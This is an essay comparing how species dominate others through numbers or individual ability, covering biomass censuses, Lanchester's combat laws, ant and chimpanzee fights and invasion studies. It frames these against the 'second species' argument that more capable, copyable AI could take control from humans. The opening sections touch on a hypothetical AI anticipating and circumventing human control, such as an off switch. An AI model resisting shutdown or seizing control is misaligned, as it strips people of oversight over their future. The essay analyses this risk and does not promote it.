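# Outnumbering and outsmarting: how species come to dominate others, and whether copyable AI is different

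## What it means for one species to dominate another

Species compete for land, food and safety, and some do far better than others. People usually attribute this success to either numbers or intelligence. They say ants and bacteria do well because there are so many of them, and humans do well because they are more intelligent than the animals around them. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that if intelligence put humans in charge of gorillas, a more intelligent machine could end up in charge of humans. AI also differs from every intelligent animal in that whoever holds a capable system can copy it as fast as they can find hardware to run the copies on.

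Writers use "dominate" loosely, sometimes to describe a group's share of living mass and sometimes its power over other species. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, call plants the dominant kingdom because they hold about 450 of the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. Here, "dominant" refers only to mass. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on evolution and AI, call *Homo sapiens* the most dominant species and support this in one sentence with two facts, either of which could be true without the other: humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and the fate of many wild species depends on what humans decide.

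### Abundance, biomass and control

Abundance, biomass and control are separate measures of dominance. Abundance is the number of living individuals in a group. Biomass is their total mass, which biologists often report as mass of carbon to exclude water. Control is one group's power to decide whether, where and in what numbers another group lives. A census can rank every group on Earth by abundance or biomass, but it can't measure control, which is a relation between two groups.

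The most complete census of mammals is *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023). It used population reports for 392 land species to build a statistical model, then used the model to estimate figures for some 4,400 more species from traits such as body mass and range. It puts wild land mammals at 22 million tonnes and sea mammals at 39 million, compared with 420 million tonnes of cattle and 390 million of people. These are wet weights; dividing by six gives the approximate mass of carbon. The same team counted almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*, so wild mammals number somewhat over 80 billion, excluding house mice and the two common rats. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer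 and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer figure for people of about 8 billion individuals and 430 million tonnes.

Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, used 489 field studies to estimate that there are 20 quadrillion ants, plus or minus 5 quadrillion. They scaled up ant densities in leaf litter samples, biome by biome, to get about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground, then added ants in trees and workers that stay in the nest. In an independent commentary, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, Fayle and Klimes (2022) calculate that this is 2.5 million ants per person. They think the estimate is too low, partly because researchers mostly sample tree ants by spraying insecticide from the ground. At one site in Borneo, this method found 40 ants per square metre, while spraying through every layer of the canopy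 found 806. The estimate of total ant biomass looks sounder than the count. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that ants make up about a tenth of the roughly 200 million tonnes of dry arthropod mass in the soil. That is roughly 10 million tonnes of carbon, compared with Schultheiss and colleagues' estimate of 12 million tonnes for all ants.

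The remaining rows are rougher. Bar-On and colleagues put bacteria at 70 billion tonnes of carbon and warn that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. In their supplement, they cite about 3 × 10²⁹ microbial cells in the sediment beneath the sea floor alone, a tenth of an older estimate that was based on unrepresentative samples. For chickens, Reducing Suffering's *How Many Wild Animals Are There* gives 24 billion, a figure taken from the bird writer Noah Strycker. This second-hand figure seems plausible, because Our World in Data has poultry at 71% of about 47 million tonnes of birds, which comes to 1.4 kg per chicken if nearly all poultry are chickens. The number of cattle in the table is calculated from their total weight and an assumed average of 300 to 400 kg per animal.

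| Group | Number alive | Biomass (million tonnes of carbon) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | at least 3 × 10²⁹ (counting archaea, a similar group of microbes) | about 70,000 | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Ants | about 20 quadrillion | about 12 | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Wild mammals | somewhat over 80 billion | about 10 | Greenspoon and colleagues; Scientific American |
| Chickens | about 24 billion | about 5 (all poultry) | Reducing Suffering; Bar-On and colleagues |
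| Humans | about 8 billion | 65 to 72 | Greenspoon and colleagues; Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Cattle | 1 to 1.4 billion | about 70 | Greenspoon and colleagues |

The rows are ordered from most to least numerous, but the order by biomass is different. Cattle are the least numerous group in the table, yet their total weight is about the same as that of people, and the two estimates for people leave it unclear which is heavier. Wild mammals outnumber people ten to one but have about a seventh of their total weight. Domestic cats, at around 2 million tonnes, outweigh all the savanna elephants in Africa.

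Some of these rankings could change. Critics of the mammal census used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species, which would put wild mammals above ants. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject this estimate in *Reply to Santini et al* because ten species account for about 85% of the mass, and because the method gives population sizes far above what specialists accept. Even if the critics are right, wild mammals would still be well below people in total mass.

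A bigger problem is that the rows are at different levels of classification. "Ants" covers more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, and "bacteria" covers a whole branch of life, while humans are one species. Among single wild species, the Antarctic krill, a small shrimp-like animal, is comparable to humanity by weight, with about 50 million tonnes of carbon.

Krill and cattle control nothing, so control doesn't track either column. Evidence of control has to come from what happens when one group acts on another. Human activity contributed to the loss of about half of all large land mammal species between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and industrial whaling cut blue whales to less than a tenth of their former number. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated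 mammals. The Weizmann Institute, whose researchers led that study, now puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes and people with their animals at 1.1 billion. Wild species can also do well around people. White-tailed deer in North America have recovered to roughly their numbers before European settlement, probably helped by the decline of wolves, and in some places people now cull them as pests.

Ants, by contrast, have a huge effect on other species but do not decide how large those species' populations will be. They turn over as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year, and whole ecosystems depend on this. For AI risk, control is the sense of dominance that matters, because being outnumbered or outweighed by machines would be harmless if people still decided what the machines did.

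### The second-species argument

A group might gain control by superior numbers, so that its rivals lose even though each member is weak. Or it might gain control by superior individual ability, meaning what one member can do alone, whether through strength, skill or intelligence. The best-known argument for worrying about AI takes the route of ability, and within ability it picks out intelligence. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets it out in steps. (AI Impacts is a research organisation, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) In paraphrase:

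1. Humans control the other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, and the main reason is superior cognition. This rests on an observation, that when people and animals want the same land people tend to get it, and on a claim about why.
2. So if another "species" appeared with better cognition than ours, humans would lose control of the future, and most of the future's value would be lost too.
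3. AI will replace humans as the "species" with the best cognition.

It follows that humans will lose control to AI, and most of what the future could have been worth along with it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its most famous form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The gorilla problem, as he calls it, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. As Boudry and Friederich spell out the analogy, the gorilla's fate now depends entirely on humans, a close cousin from which it split some 10 million years ago. Strength can't explain human dominance over gorillas, because a gorilla is much stronger than a person. Intelligence could explain it, but so could numbers, since people vastly outnumber gorillas and much of what happens to gorilla habitat happens because so many people want land.

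The observation about land is the safest part of the argument, at least for large animals. The claim about why people win is much more open to dispute. One objection AI Impacts lists is that human dominance may come from culture, meaning the ability to communicate and store information outside any one head, rather than from individual brains. If so, a single very clever machine is a poor match for human culture.

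"Cognition" is also vague. A pocket calculator does sums better than any human, but this gives it no control over people. Richard Ngo's 2020 version of the argument, which AI Impacts quotes, handles this fairly well by limiting the claim to the kinds of task that humans use to keep and exercise control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one such task in 2015, when he asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this much better.

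The argument that losing control means losing most of the future's value also assumes that the new species wants something different from what people want, or at least doesn't care what people want. The bare premises don't include this assumption, but Ngo makes it explicit in saying that his worry applies if the AIs don't want to obey. Without it, a world controlled by AI could still be good, just as a child can do well under a decent guardian.

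Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI risk, concedes that the argument is far from airtight and uses it mainly when he has two sentences to explain the subject. His wording differs from AI Impacts' in that he supposes advanced AIs would be like a second species "more powerful than humans". The difference matters because a group could be more powerful by having cleverer members, more members, or both.

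### Elephants and moths

The strongest objection on the AI Impacts page to the claim that intelligence generally leads to dominance compares elephants with moths. Elephants are much more intelligent, but it is hard to name any sense in which they have dominated moths.

How much the example of elephants and moths weakens the second-species argument depends on how we measure dominance. Moths surely far outnumber the half a million or so savanna elephants, but that only shows that clever animals can be rare, which is consistent with the argument. Comparing the total weight of each wouldn't weaken it either, since the argument isn't about biomass. The example does weaken the argument if dominance means control, because elephants don't decide whether moths live, where they live, or how many there are. Elephants surely affect moths when they strip or flatten trees, but in the same way that ants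 affect plants.

The same pair also casts doubt on the idea that a species can dominate another by outnumbering it, although AI Impacts does not use the example that way. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths, and moths far outnumber elephants, but neither controls the other.

A defender of the argument might reply that elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, while the premise concerns conflicts, chiefly over land. That is fair, but it narrows the claim to intelligence bringing control only over groups that are in the way. A better reply is that control depends on particular abilities, such as planning years ahead or organising large groups, and that elephants have too little of these for their advantage over moths to matter. Humans do have these abilities, so this reply explains human control but weakens the inference about AI. If control depends on passing some threshold,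 humans have already passed it, and it is no longer obvious that a machine further past it would control us in the way we control gorillas. It might, but the animal comparison alone can't settle the question, because only one species has ever passed the threshold.

### Weights, copies, compute and inference

None of this has yet used the feature that sets AI apart from any animal, and a few terms are needed to describe it.

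A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, and training adjusts them until the results are good. Engineers store the weights in a file, which they can copy exactly, like any other file.

Here, a copy means one running instance of a model, not a stored file. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, each on a different task. Running a trained model is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, which means processing work, measured in floating-point operations or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). The word also refers to the hardware that does this work. Developers do the main training of a model once, but every copy uses inference compute for as long as it runs. The number of copies that can run at once therefore depends on the hardware.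 If one copy needs a thousand operations a second and the available machines can do a million, a thousand copies can run.

A new copy of an AI model starts with everything the model learned in training, whereas an elephant is born without its mother's experience, after nearly two years of pregnancy, and needs many more years to grow and learn. For AI, then, abundance is the number of copies running, and individual ability is what one copy can do alone. Biomass has no useful counterpart, and control keeps its earlier meaning.

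The second-species argument, as AI Impacts states it, relies only on AI's ability and leaves out copying, while the writer Holden Karnofsky has argued from numbers instead. Humans and other species have mostly each held one of these two advantages. Ants and bacteria, for example, outnumber people but are less intelligent. People now have both advantages over gorillas, but the human population grew slowly because each child takes years to raise. No group has ever been ahead of humans in both numbers and intelligence, which raises the question of whether AI could be the first.

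## When numbers beat individual strength

Fighting is only one way for a species to gain control of another, but it is where the trade-off between numbers and individual ability is easiest to calculate. The English engineer Frederick William Lanchester did so during the First World War with two equations, now called Lanchester's laws. In these laws, ability means only how quickly one fighter kills opponents. Under both, a small group of good fighters can beat a larger group of poor ones, but how good they have to be differs greatly between the two laws. Which law applies depends on how many fighters can reach an enemy at the same time.

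### When every fighter can attack at once

Let A and B stand for the number of fighters still alive on each side, and a and b for the ability of each fighter. If everyone can attack at once, as riflemen can across an open field, each side loses fighters at a rate equal to the number of its enemies times their ability:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes over time, with a minus sign because the number falls. Dividing one equation by the other gets rid of time and leaves dA/dB = bB/aA, or aA dA = bB dB. Adding up the losses from the start of the battle, when the sides number A₀ and B₀, gives

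a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

So aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A wins because side B runs out of fighters first. A side's strength is therefore its fighters' ability times the square of their number, which gives the "square law" its name. Numbers count twice because a bigger side does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more fighters.

Suppose 100 fighters, each four times as able as their opponents, meet 300. The 100 have a strength of 4 × 100², or 40,000, and the 300 have 1 × 300², or 90,000. The 300 win with a strength of 50,000 remaining, which means about 224 survivors, the square root of 50,000. At first the 100 kill faster than they die, but they lose a larger share of their force. By the time half of them are dead, the other side still has about 245 fighters. The odds have gone from three to one to nearly five to one, and the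 larger side is now killing faster.

### When fighters pair off

In a tunnel or a mountain pass, a large group can't surround a small one. Suppose the battle becomes a series of duels, with the surplus members of the larger side waiting for a place. The number of duels under way is then the size of the smaller side, and both sides' losses depend on that same number:

dA/dt = −b × (the smaller of A and B)

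dB/dt = −a × (the smaller of A and B)

Dividing one side's loss rate by the other's gives dA/dB = b/a, and adding up the losses gives a(A₀ − A) = b(B₀ − B). Under this linear law, a side's strength is its ability times its number, with no squaring.

The 100 abler fighters now win the same battle, with a strength of 400 against 300. They kill four opponents for each fighter they lose, so they lose 75 in killing all 300 and have 25 left.

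Lanchester derived the linear law differently, from a model in which each side's losses are proportional to A times B. This can happen when both sides fire into an area without aiming, so that a bigger group is easier to hit. Cerny (2018) credits the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge with connecting the law to duels in 1993. But according to *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003), Lanchester had already described duels in words, without writing equations for them. The duel and unaimed-fire models give the same condition for winning.

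In general, a side outnumbered k to one needs k² times its opponent's individual ability to break even under the square law, and k times under the linear law. At three to one, that means nine times or three times. The 100 fighters in the example have four times the ability, so they would win a battle that follows the linear law and lose one that follows the square law.

### When ability also protects

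Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons argue that numbers matter less in fights between most social animals than in the battles Lanchester had in mind. Lanchester was thinking of soldiers with guns, whose marksmanship protects them only by letting them kill an attacker first. Animals mostly fight by grappling, biting and stinging, so the size and strength that help an animal kill also help it survive.

Numbers also have a different effect when fighters must make contact. Ten archers can do the same damage to 100 opponents as to 40, provided they find targets equally fast. But ants have to bump into each other before they can fight, so the death rate on each side depends on the size of both. Two ants may kill an opponent much more easily than one could, but a tenth attacker adds little, if it can reach the victim at all.

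The lecture notes *Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals* put most of this into one formula: a side outnumbered k to 1 needs k^(θ/λ) times the individual ability to break even. The exponent θ (theta) measures how heavily numbers count, and λ (lambda) is above 1 if ability protects its owner as well as harming the enemy. The square law has θ = 2 and λ = 1, and the linear law has both equal to 1. Diminishing returns from extra attackers need a separate formula. The table gives the results for two sets of odds.

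| How the fight works | Ability needed at 3 to 1 | Ability needed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can attack at once (square law) | 9 times | 100 times |
| Everyone can attack, but extra attackers add less and less | 5 times | 24 times |
| Duels (linear law) | 3 times | 10 times |
| Extra attackers add less and less, and ability also protects | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Both sides' numbers and abilities affect each side's death rate equally | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |

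The rows with diminishing returns assume that a group reaches half its top killing rate when it outnumbers the enemy three to one. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons chose that figure as an illustration, and nobody measured it. At ten to one, each member of the smaller side might need to be a hundred times as able as an enemy or only about three times, depending on details that would be hard to see in a real fight.

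### Do ants obey the laws?

Biologists took up the square law before anyone had checked it on animals. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons list half a dozen uses in their review. For example, the law could explain why army ants rely on large numbers of workers smaller than their prey, and why leaf-cutting ants send small workers rather than big soldiers to territorial battles. McGlynn used it in 2000 to explain why ants with small workers compete better when they forage in the open than in tight spaces. These patterns fit the square law, but a group's strength could also grow faster than its numbers for other reasons, such as fighters coordinating their attacks. As of 2003, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons knew of no study that had tested whether Lanchester's equations correctly predicted casualties among animals. Data from human warfare generally failed to support the square law, even where armies could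 concentrate their attacks.

They also proposed pitting ants from two groups against each other at different starting odds to see which law fits the deaths. Plowes and Adams counted the dead in fire ant battles in 2005, and the results did not confirm the square law.

Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, staged battles between two closely related ants that allow a similar check. *Lasius neglectus*, an invasive species, attacks readily and gangs up on opponents. *Lasius paralienus*, a European native, is slightly larger and stronger in duels. The researchers put five natives in a small dish with 10 to 15 invaders, or ten of each, repeated each match-up five times and counted the survivors after five hours.

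If the linear law held, the number of invaders that died for each dead native would be the same in every match-up. The average counts give about 2.7 with ten ants on each side, about 3 with five natives against 12 or 13 invaders, and less than 1 with five natives against 15. Under the square law, the ratio between the drops in the square of each side's number would be constant, but it varies from about 2 to about 11. Neither law fits well, although with five runs per match-up some of the variation must be chance. On average, 3.4 invaders survived when 13 started and 10.6 when 14 did, which looks like too big a jump for one extra ant to explain. The largest fighting groups contained only four ants, which supports the idea that there is a limit to ganging up.

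### Knights, swordsmen and meat ants

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) ran the most direct test of whether terrain matters in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*. They began by pitting Teutonic Knights against weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen in the computer game *Age of Empires II*, where they could repeat a battle as often as they liked with identical soldiers. A lone Knight won every duel but lost to five or more Swordsmen.

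In an account for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Lymbery and colleagues report that nine Knights could beat up to 50 Swordsmen on open ground and up to 70 on a map where water barriers funnelled the attackers. The barriers therefore let the Knights win when outnumbered by about 7.8 to one, up from about 5.6 to one. Terrain changed the winner for a force of 60 Swordsmen, which overwhelmed the Knights in the open but would have lost among the barriers.

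A separate war-game experiment, *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels*, added fighters rather than obstacles. Computer-controlled combatants with improved fighting power had a large advantage in duels, but the advantage shrank as more combatants joined.

Lymbery and colleagues then tested real ants. They put 20 Australian meat ants in a plastic container with 5 to 200 Argentine ants, a small invasive species that lives in huge, cooperative colonies. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor to form lanes. A meat ant is about 8 mm long and an Argentine ant about 2 mm, and ZME Science reports that the meat ant has nearly 40 times the mass.

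The strips reduced the number of meat ants that died, as the theory predicts, but didn't change the winner. *Ant Battles*, a summary in the trade magazine Professional Pest Manager, says the meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one in bare containers. According to ZME Science, this took less than 24 hours.

The experiment supports the claim that obstacles reduce the value of numbers, but it doesn't confirm the square law. For 20 meat ants to beat 200 Argentine ants under that law, each would need to be more than a hundred times as able as an opponent. If ability were proportional to weight, the meat ants should have started losing in the open at about 126 Argentine ants. Maybe a meat ant is a hundred times as good a killer, but I think it's more likely that the square law overstates the value of numbers when fighters have to grapple, as Adams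 and Mesterton-Gibbons suggest.

Outside the laboratory, Argentine ants often displace larger native ants, especially on disturbed land. Lymbery and colleagues suggest that clearing undergrowth and debris creates open battlefields where numbers count for more, and that putting natural debris back might help the natives. This is plausible, but meat ants also won in bare containers, so open ground alone can't explain their losses in the wild. Wild colonies can also bring far more than ten ants for every opponent and replace their dead. Even in the field, though, the more numerous ants don't always win. *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant* reports that two large native ants, *Lasius grandis* and *Tapinoma nigerrimum*, outfought Argentine ants one against one in laboratory tests in Portugal. Both also competed strongly in tests on whole colonies, which may be why one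 part of the Algarve has no Argentine ants in its citrus groves.

### When chimpanzees join a fight

Members of neighbouring chimpanzee groups are roughly equal in ability, so numbers should largely decide their fights. In *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) used Lanchester's theory to work out when entering a fight is worth the risk. Researchers can test such predictions by playing a recorded call from a male outsider and watching who approaches. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review of this research, the models and playback experiments together suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by a factor of 1.5.

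Lanchester's equations show why waiting for those odds could be worthwhile. If three equal fighters attack two and everyone can join in, the three win and lose on average about a quarter of their strength. If they fight in duels, the three still win but lose two-thirds of their strength. A chimpanzee that can help surround an enemy therefore runs much less risk than one that has to fight alone.

In one playback experiment, only parties with at least three adult males approached the call. Two males would have outnumbered a single caller two to one, so these chimpanzees were more cautious than the 1.5 figure implies, perhaps because a caller may have silent companions nearby. At the Taï and Ngogo field sites, patrols that approached intruders tended to be larger and to contain more males than patrols that retreated. This is good evidence that chimpanzees take numbers into account, but weaker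 evidence for the square law, because the experiments measured willingness to fight rather than deaths.

### Ants that evolved cheaper workers

A colony has limited food, so it has to choose between raising a few strong workers and many weaker ones, much as mammals trade large brains against fast reproduction. Suppose a worker with half the ability needs half the food, so the colony can raise twice as many. Its fighting strength stays the same under the linear law but doubles under the square law, because doubling the number of workers quadruples strength and halving their ability halves it. Where many ants can attack at once, a colony should therefore do better with many weaker workers.

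Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) looked for this trade-off across the ant family in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*. They used X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species to measure the cuticle, the outer shell that protects an insect and anchors its muscles. Cuticle takes a lot of nitrogen to build. Its share of a worker's body volume ranged from under 7% to 35%, and workers in species with larger colonies had less of it for their body size. Among the 325 species with complete data, colony size explained more of the variation than diet or climate did.

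Each worker took fewer resources to produce, but workers did not become smaller. Larger colonies in this study tended to have larger workers, contrary to some biologists' proposal that ants built large colonies by shrinking their workers. Some lineages, including army ants and leaf-cutting ants, have kept fairly good armour in colonies of millions, although even among these the larger colonies tend to have thinner-shelled workers.

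It is hard to tell which change came first. Thin cuticle frees nitrogen for raising more workers, but a large colony can also defend its members collectively, which reduces their need for armour. Matte and colleagues compared statistical models of both directions and found only slightly better support for thin cuticle leading to large colonies. The two changes may well have reinforced each other.

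Evan Economo, the study's senior author, mentioned Lanchester's laws when discussing the results, according to *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power*, a press release from his institute, OIST. The connection is suggestive but loose, because the study measured armour, for which Lanchester's equations have no separate term, and large colonies also have advantages in foraging and disease control that are unrelated to battle. Ant lineages with less cuticle also split into new species faster, which biologists often treat as a sign of evolutionary success, but colony size by itself was not associated with faster splitting. One possible reason for the link with cuticle is that ants with less of it need less nitrogen and can live in poorer habitats, so having less cuticle may have helped ants spread even where it did not help them win fights.

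### What the equations leave out

Most competition between species is over food, space and other resources, and one species can lose that competition without fighting the other. People can take gorillas' habitat by farming it. An ant colony can lose most of its battles and still take over territory if it finds food and raises new workers faster than its rival. Lanchester's equations can't represent this, because they start with two groups of fixed size and only subtract from them.

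Adding recruitment changes the results a good deal, even for human armies. In *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts*, Rinaldi, Gragnani and colleagues (2022) modeled conflicts in which each side recruits in response to its losses or to the damage it inflicts. Two regular armies can then settle into a lasting stalemate, but a very small increase in one side's recruitment can lead to the other side's defeat. With more than two groups, the fighting can rise and fall without ever repeating the same pattern.

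The equations also assume that everyone fights to the end, while real animals often decline to fight or run away. ZME Science reports that when Lymbery and colleagues put one meat ant with one Argentine ant, usually nothing happened. A chimpanzee patrol that retreats from a larger group can fight later at better odds, which a model of a battle to the death can't represent.

Surprise and planning are missing too, although they can matter more than either number or ability. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of the German assault troops of 1918, who slipped through enemy lines at chosen points and helped to break defences that had held for almost four years. In the worked battle, a plan can change the result even when both sides keep the same numbers and fighting ability. The 100 able fighters all die if they meet all 300 opponents in the open. If they can arrange to fight them one group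 of 100 at a time, the square law predicts that they will have about 87 left after the first group, 71 after the second and 50 after the third.

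## Whether more intelligent species win

Species rarely meet in a single battle, where a good plan can in theory beat superior numbers. Animal introductions provide a better test of whether intelligence helps a species win. For centuries, people have released animals outside their native ranges, on purpose or by accident, and historical records show which releases led to lasting populations. If intelligence helps, clever species should have succeeded more often.

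Researchers count the introduction of a species to a new country as a success if the population sustains itself, even if it never displaces a native species. These studies therefore test only whether intelligence helps a species establish itself, which is the first step toward dominating others.

### Brain size and survival in new places

An animal in an unfamiliar place has to find food it has never eaten and escape predators it has never met. Many biologists suspect that a larger brain helps by letting the animal learn and change its behaviour. Nobody can give hundreds of species the same intelligence test, so researchers instead use relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body weight.

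The first support for the idea came from birds. In a global study of 645 introductions of 195 species, birds with relatively large brains established themselves more often. Marino (2005) explained in *Big brains do matter in new environments*, a commentary on that study, that the underlying puzzle was why some species have such large brains despite the resources needed to grow and run them.

*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) then looked at mammals, using brain measurements for 66 introduced species and records of more than 440 introductions, about three-quarters of which succeeded. Species with brains that were large for their body size succeeded more often, even after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released, the range of habitats each species uses, and the tendency of related species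 to have similar results. Absolute brain size made no difference.

Amphibians and reptiles are a harder test of the hypothesis, because they have smaller forebrains and biologists generally think their behaviour is simpler. Yet *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) found much the same pattern in 561 introductions of 72 species. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often in six of the seven world regions studied. In three of those six, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and two of those three had only one or two failed introductions to compare with the successes. In Australasia, the seventh region, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy, but they did not test this.

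Other studies have found no advantage to having a larger brain. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (Dickinson, Young and colleagues, 2023) lists 73 parrot species that birdwatchers had seen in the contiguous United States, mostly descended from escaped or released pets. About a third of the species breed there. Relative brain size did not predict which species did (p = 0.341, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time). The only factor that predicted breeding was how long ago the species had arrived.

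The parrot result is weaker evidence than it looks. Parrots as a group have very large brains for their size, so a comparison among parrots can't show whether a parrot's brain is better to have than a pigeon's. Dickinson and colleagues also had no figures for how many birds of each species had escaped, and they call their model cursory.

There are null results for fish and crows as well as parrots. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that the ecologist John Drake analysed 39 species of introduced fish and found that parental investment and the number of offspring mattered, while brain size did not. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island animals, lists a comparison of 40 crow and raven species in which brain size did not predict which had colonised islands.

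Birds that reach remote islands without human help don't seem to be especially large-brained either. Sayol, Downing and colleagues (2018), in *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, compared 110 island species with 1,821 others. Island birds do have relatively large brains, but their mainland ancestors did not. Large-brained families, such as crows and parrots, were no more likely to have island species than small-brained ones, such as pigeons and rails. The larger brains mostly evolved after the birds arrived, perhaps because island birds can't fly elsewhere in a bad year and have to find new ways to feed themselves. Looking only at today's island birds could therefore give the false impression that large brains helped their ancestors colonise.

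### How many animals people released

Propagule pressure is how many individuals of a species people release in a new place, and how often. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2005), in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion*, proposed it as a key explanation for why some introduced populations succeed and others fail. Researchers were then struggling to find any factor that consistently explained invasions. There are still many theories, and Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, count 34 major hypotheses about what makes introduced species succeed.

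Small groups can die out through bad luck even in a place that suits them. If the sexes are equally common, four animals picked at random have a one in eight chance of all being the same sex. For 40 animals, the chance is less than one in 500 billion. A storm or outbreak of disease can also kill every member of a small group, while a larger group is more likely to have survivors.

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 between propagule pressure and success, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 11 experiments that reported whether each population survived, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of success by about 11. A population with a 20% chance of establishing itself would have a nearly 75% chance with ten times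 as many individuals. Most of the benefit came from increasing the number released from 10 to 100, so further increases add little.

Moulton and Cropper (2019) dispute this. In *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, they analysed 832 releases of birds and found no sign that larger releases did better. They also point out that game managers often release birds where a population already exists, so researchers who count every bird ever released there may credit later releases with an earlier success. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) re-analysed the same data in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. They attribute the null result to flawed statistics and report a strong positive effect of release size. The experiments support their conclusion and avoid the counting problem,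 because experimenters decide how many animals to release before knowing whether the population will survive.

The studies use different units, so it is hard to compare the effects of numbers released and brain size exactly. In the mammal study, the usual statistic for how clearly a factor stands out from chance is 15.6 for numbers released and 9.2 for relative brain size, so the evidence for an effect of numbers is stronger, though the effect itself need not be larger. The two factors also work partly in different ways. Sol and colleagues suggest that a larger brain helps animals find food and avoid enemies, which allows the population to grow, and may also protect the population from bad luck by reducing deaths. Releasing more animals protects mainly against bad luck, and even a large group will die out if it can't find food.

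### What brain size leaves out

Brain size is a poor measure of intelligence, which may explain some of the conflicting results. *Bird brains*, a commentary on animal cognition, reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. Comparing species by brain weight would badly underrate these birds. Researchers also disagree on whether to adjust for body size. Sol and colleagues cite research showing that overall brain size predicts cognitive ability in primates better than relative brain size does, yet among introduced mammals only relative size was associated with success.

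A larger brain may also help in ways that have little to do with intelligence. Amphibians and reptiles have no structure directly comparable to the forebrain of a bird or mammal, so Amiel and colleagues could not tell whether the successful species were better at learning or just had better senses and coordination.

Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, avoided the problem by measuring behaviour. They compared a database of published reports of birds eating a new food or finding a new way to get food with records of more than 12,000 introductions of 247 species. Species with more reported innovations established themselves more often, and new techniques mattered more than new foods. Propagule pressure was the strongest predictor, but innovation was a close second, ahead of similarity to the native climate.

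This is probably the best evidence that something like intelligence helps an introduced species, though it is imperfect because birdwatchers are more likely to report odd behaviour in birds they see often. It also casts doubt on the older studies, since the number of innovations had essentially no correlation with brain size among the 144 species for which Wang and Liu had both figures. At least one of these measures, and possibly both, must be a poor measure of the flexibility that biologists care about.

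Species averages can also hide important differences between individuals. Carrete and Tella (2011), in *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size*, studied birds moving into a recently built South American city. Larger-brained species were more likely to move in, but brain size explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for how much individuals within a species varied in their fear of people and cars. A generally timid species could colonise the city if a few members were bold. Gonzalez-Suarez, Bacher and Jeschke (2015), in *Intraspecific trait variation is correlated with establishment success of alien mammals*, report a related pattern among introduced mammals.

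### Why clever animals are rarely numerous

Evolution seldom produces animals that are both highly intelligent and numerous, even if both traits help, because brains need a lot of energy. Weight for weight, the brain is among the organs that use the most. A human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Growing and feeding a large-brained baby also leaves a mother with less energy for having more babies.

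Large brains also take time to develop, and Sayol and colleagues describe a slow life, with long development and late breeding, as a prerequisite for evolving one. A longer life gives an animal more time to use what it learns. But a slow life limits how fast a population can grow. Chimpanzees and elephants, for example, usually have one baby at a time, several years apart. If two populations each double every generation, one with three-month generations, which mice can have, grows sixteenfold in a year, while one with 25-year generations takes a century to grow as much.

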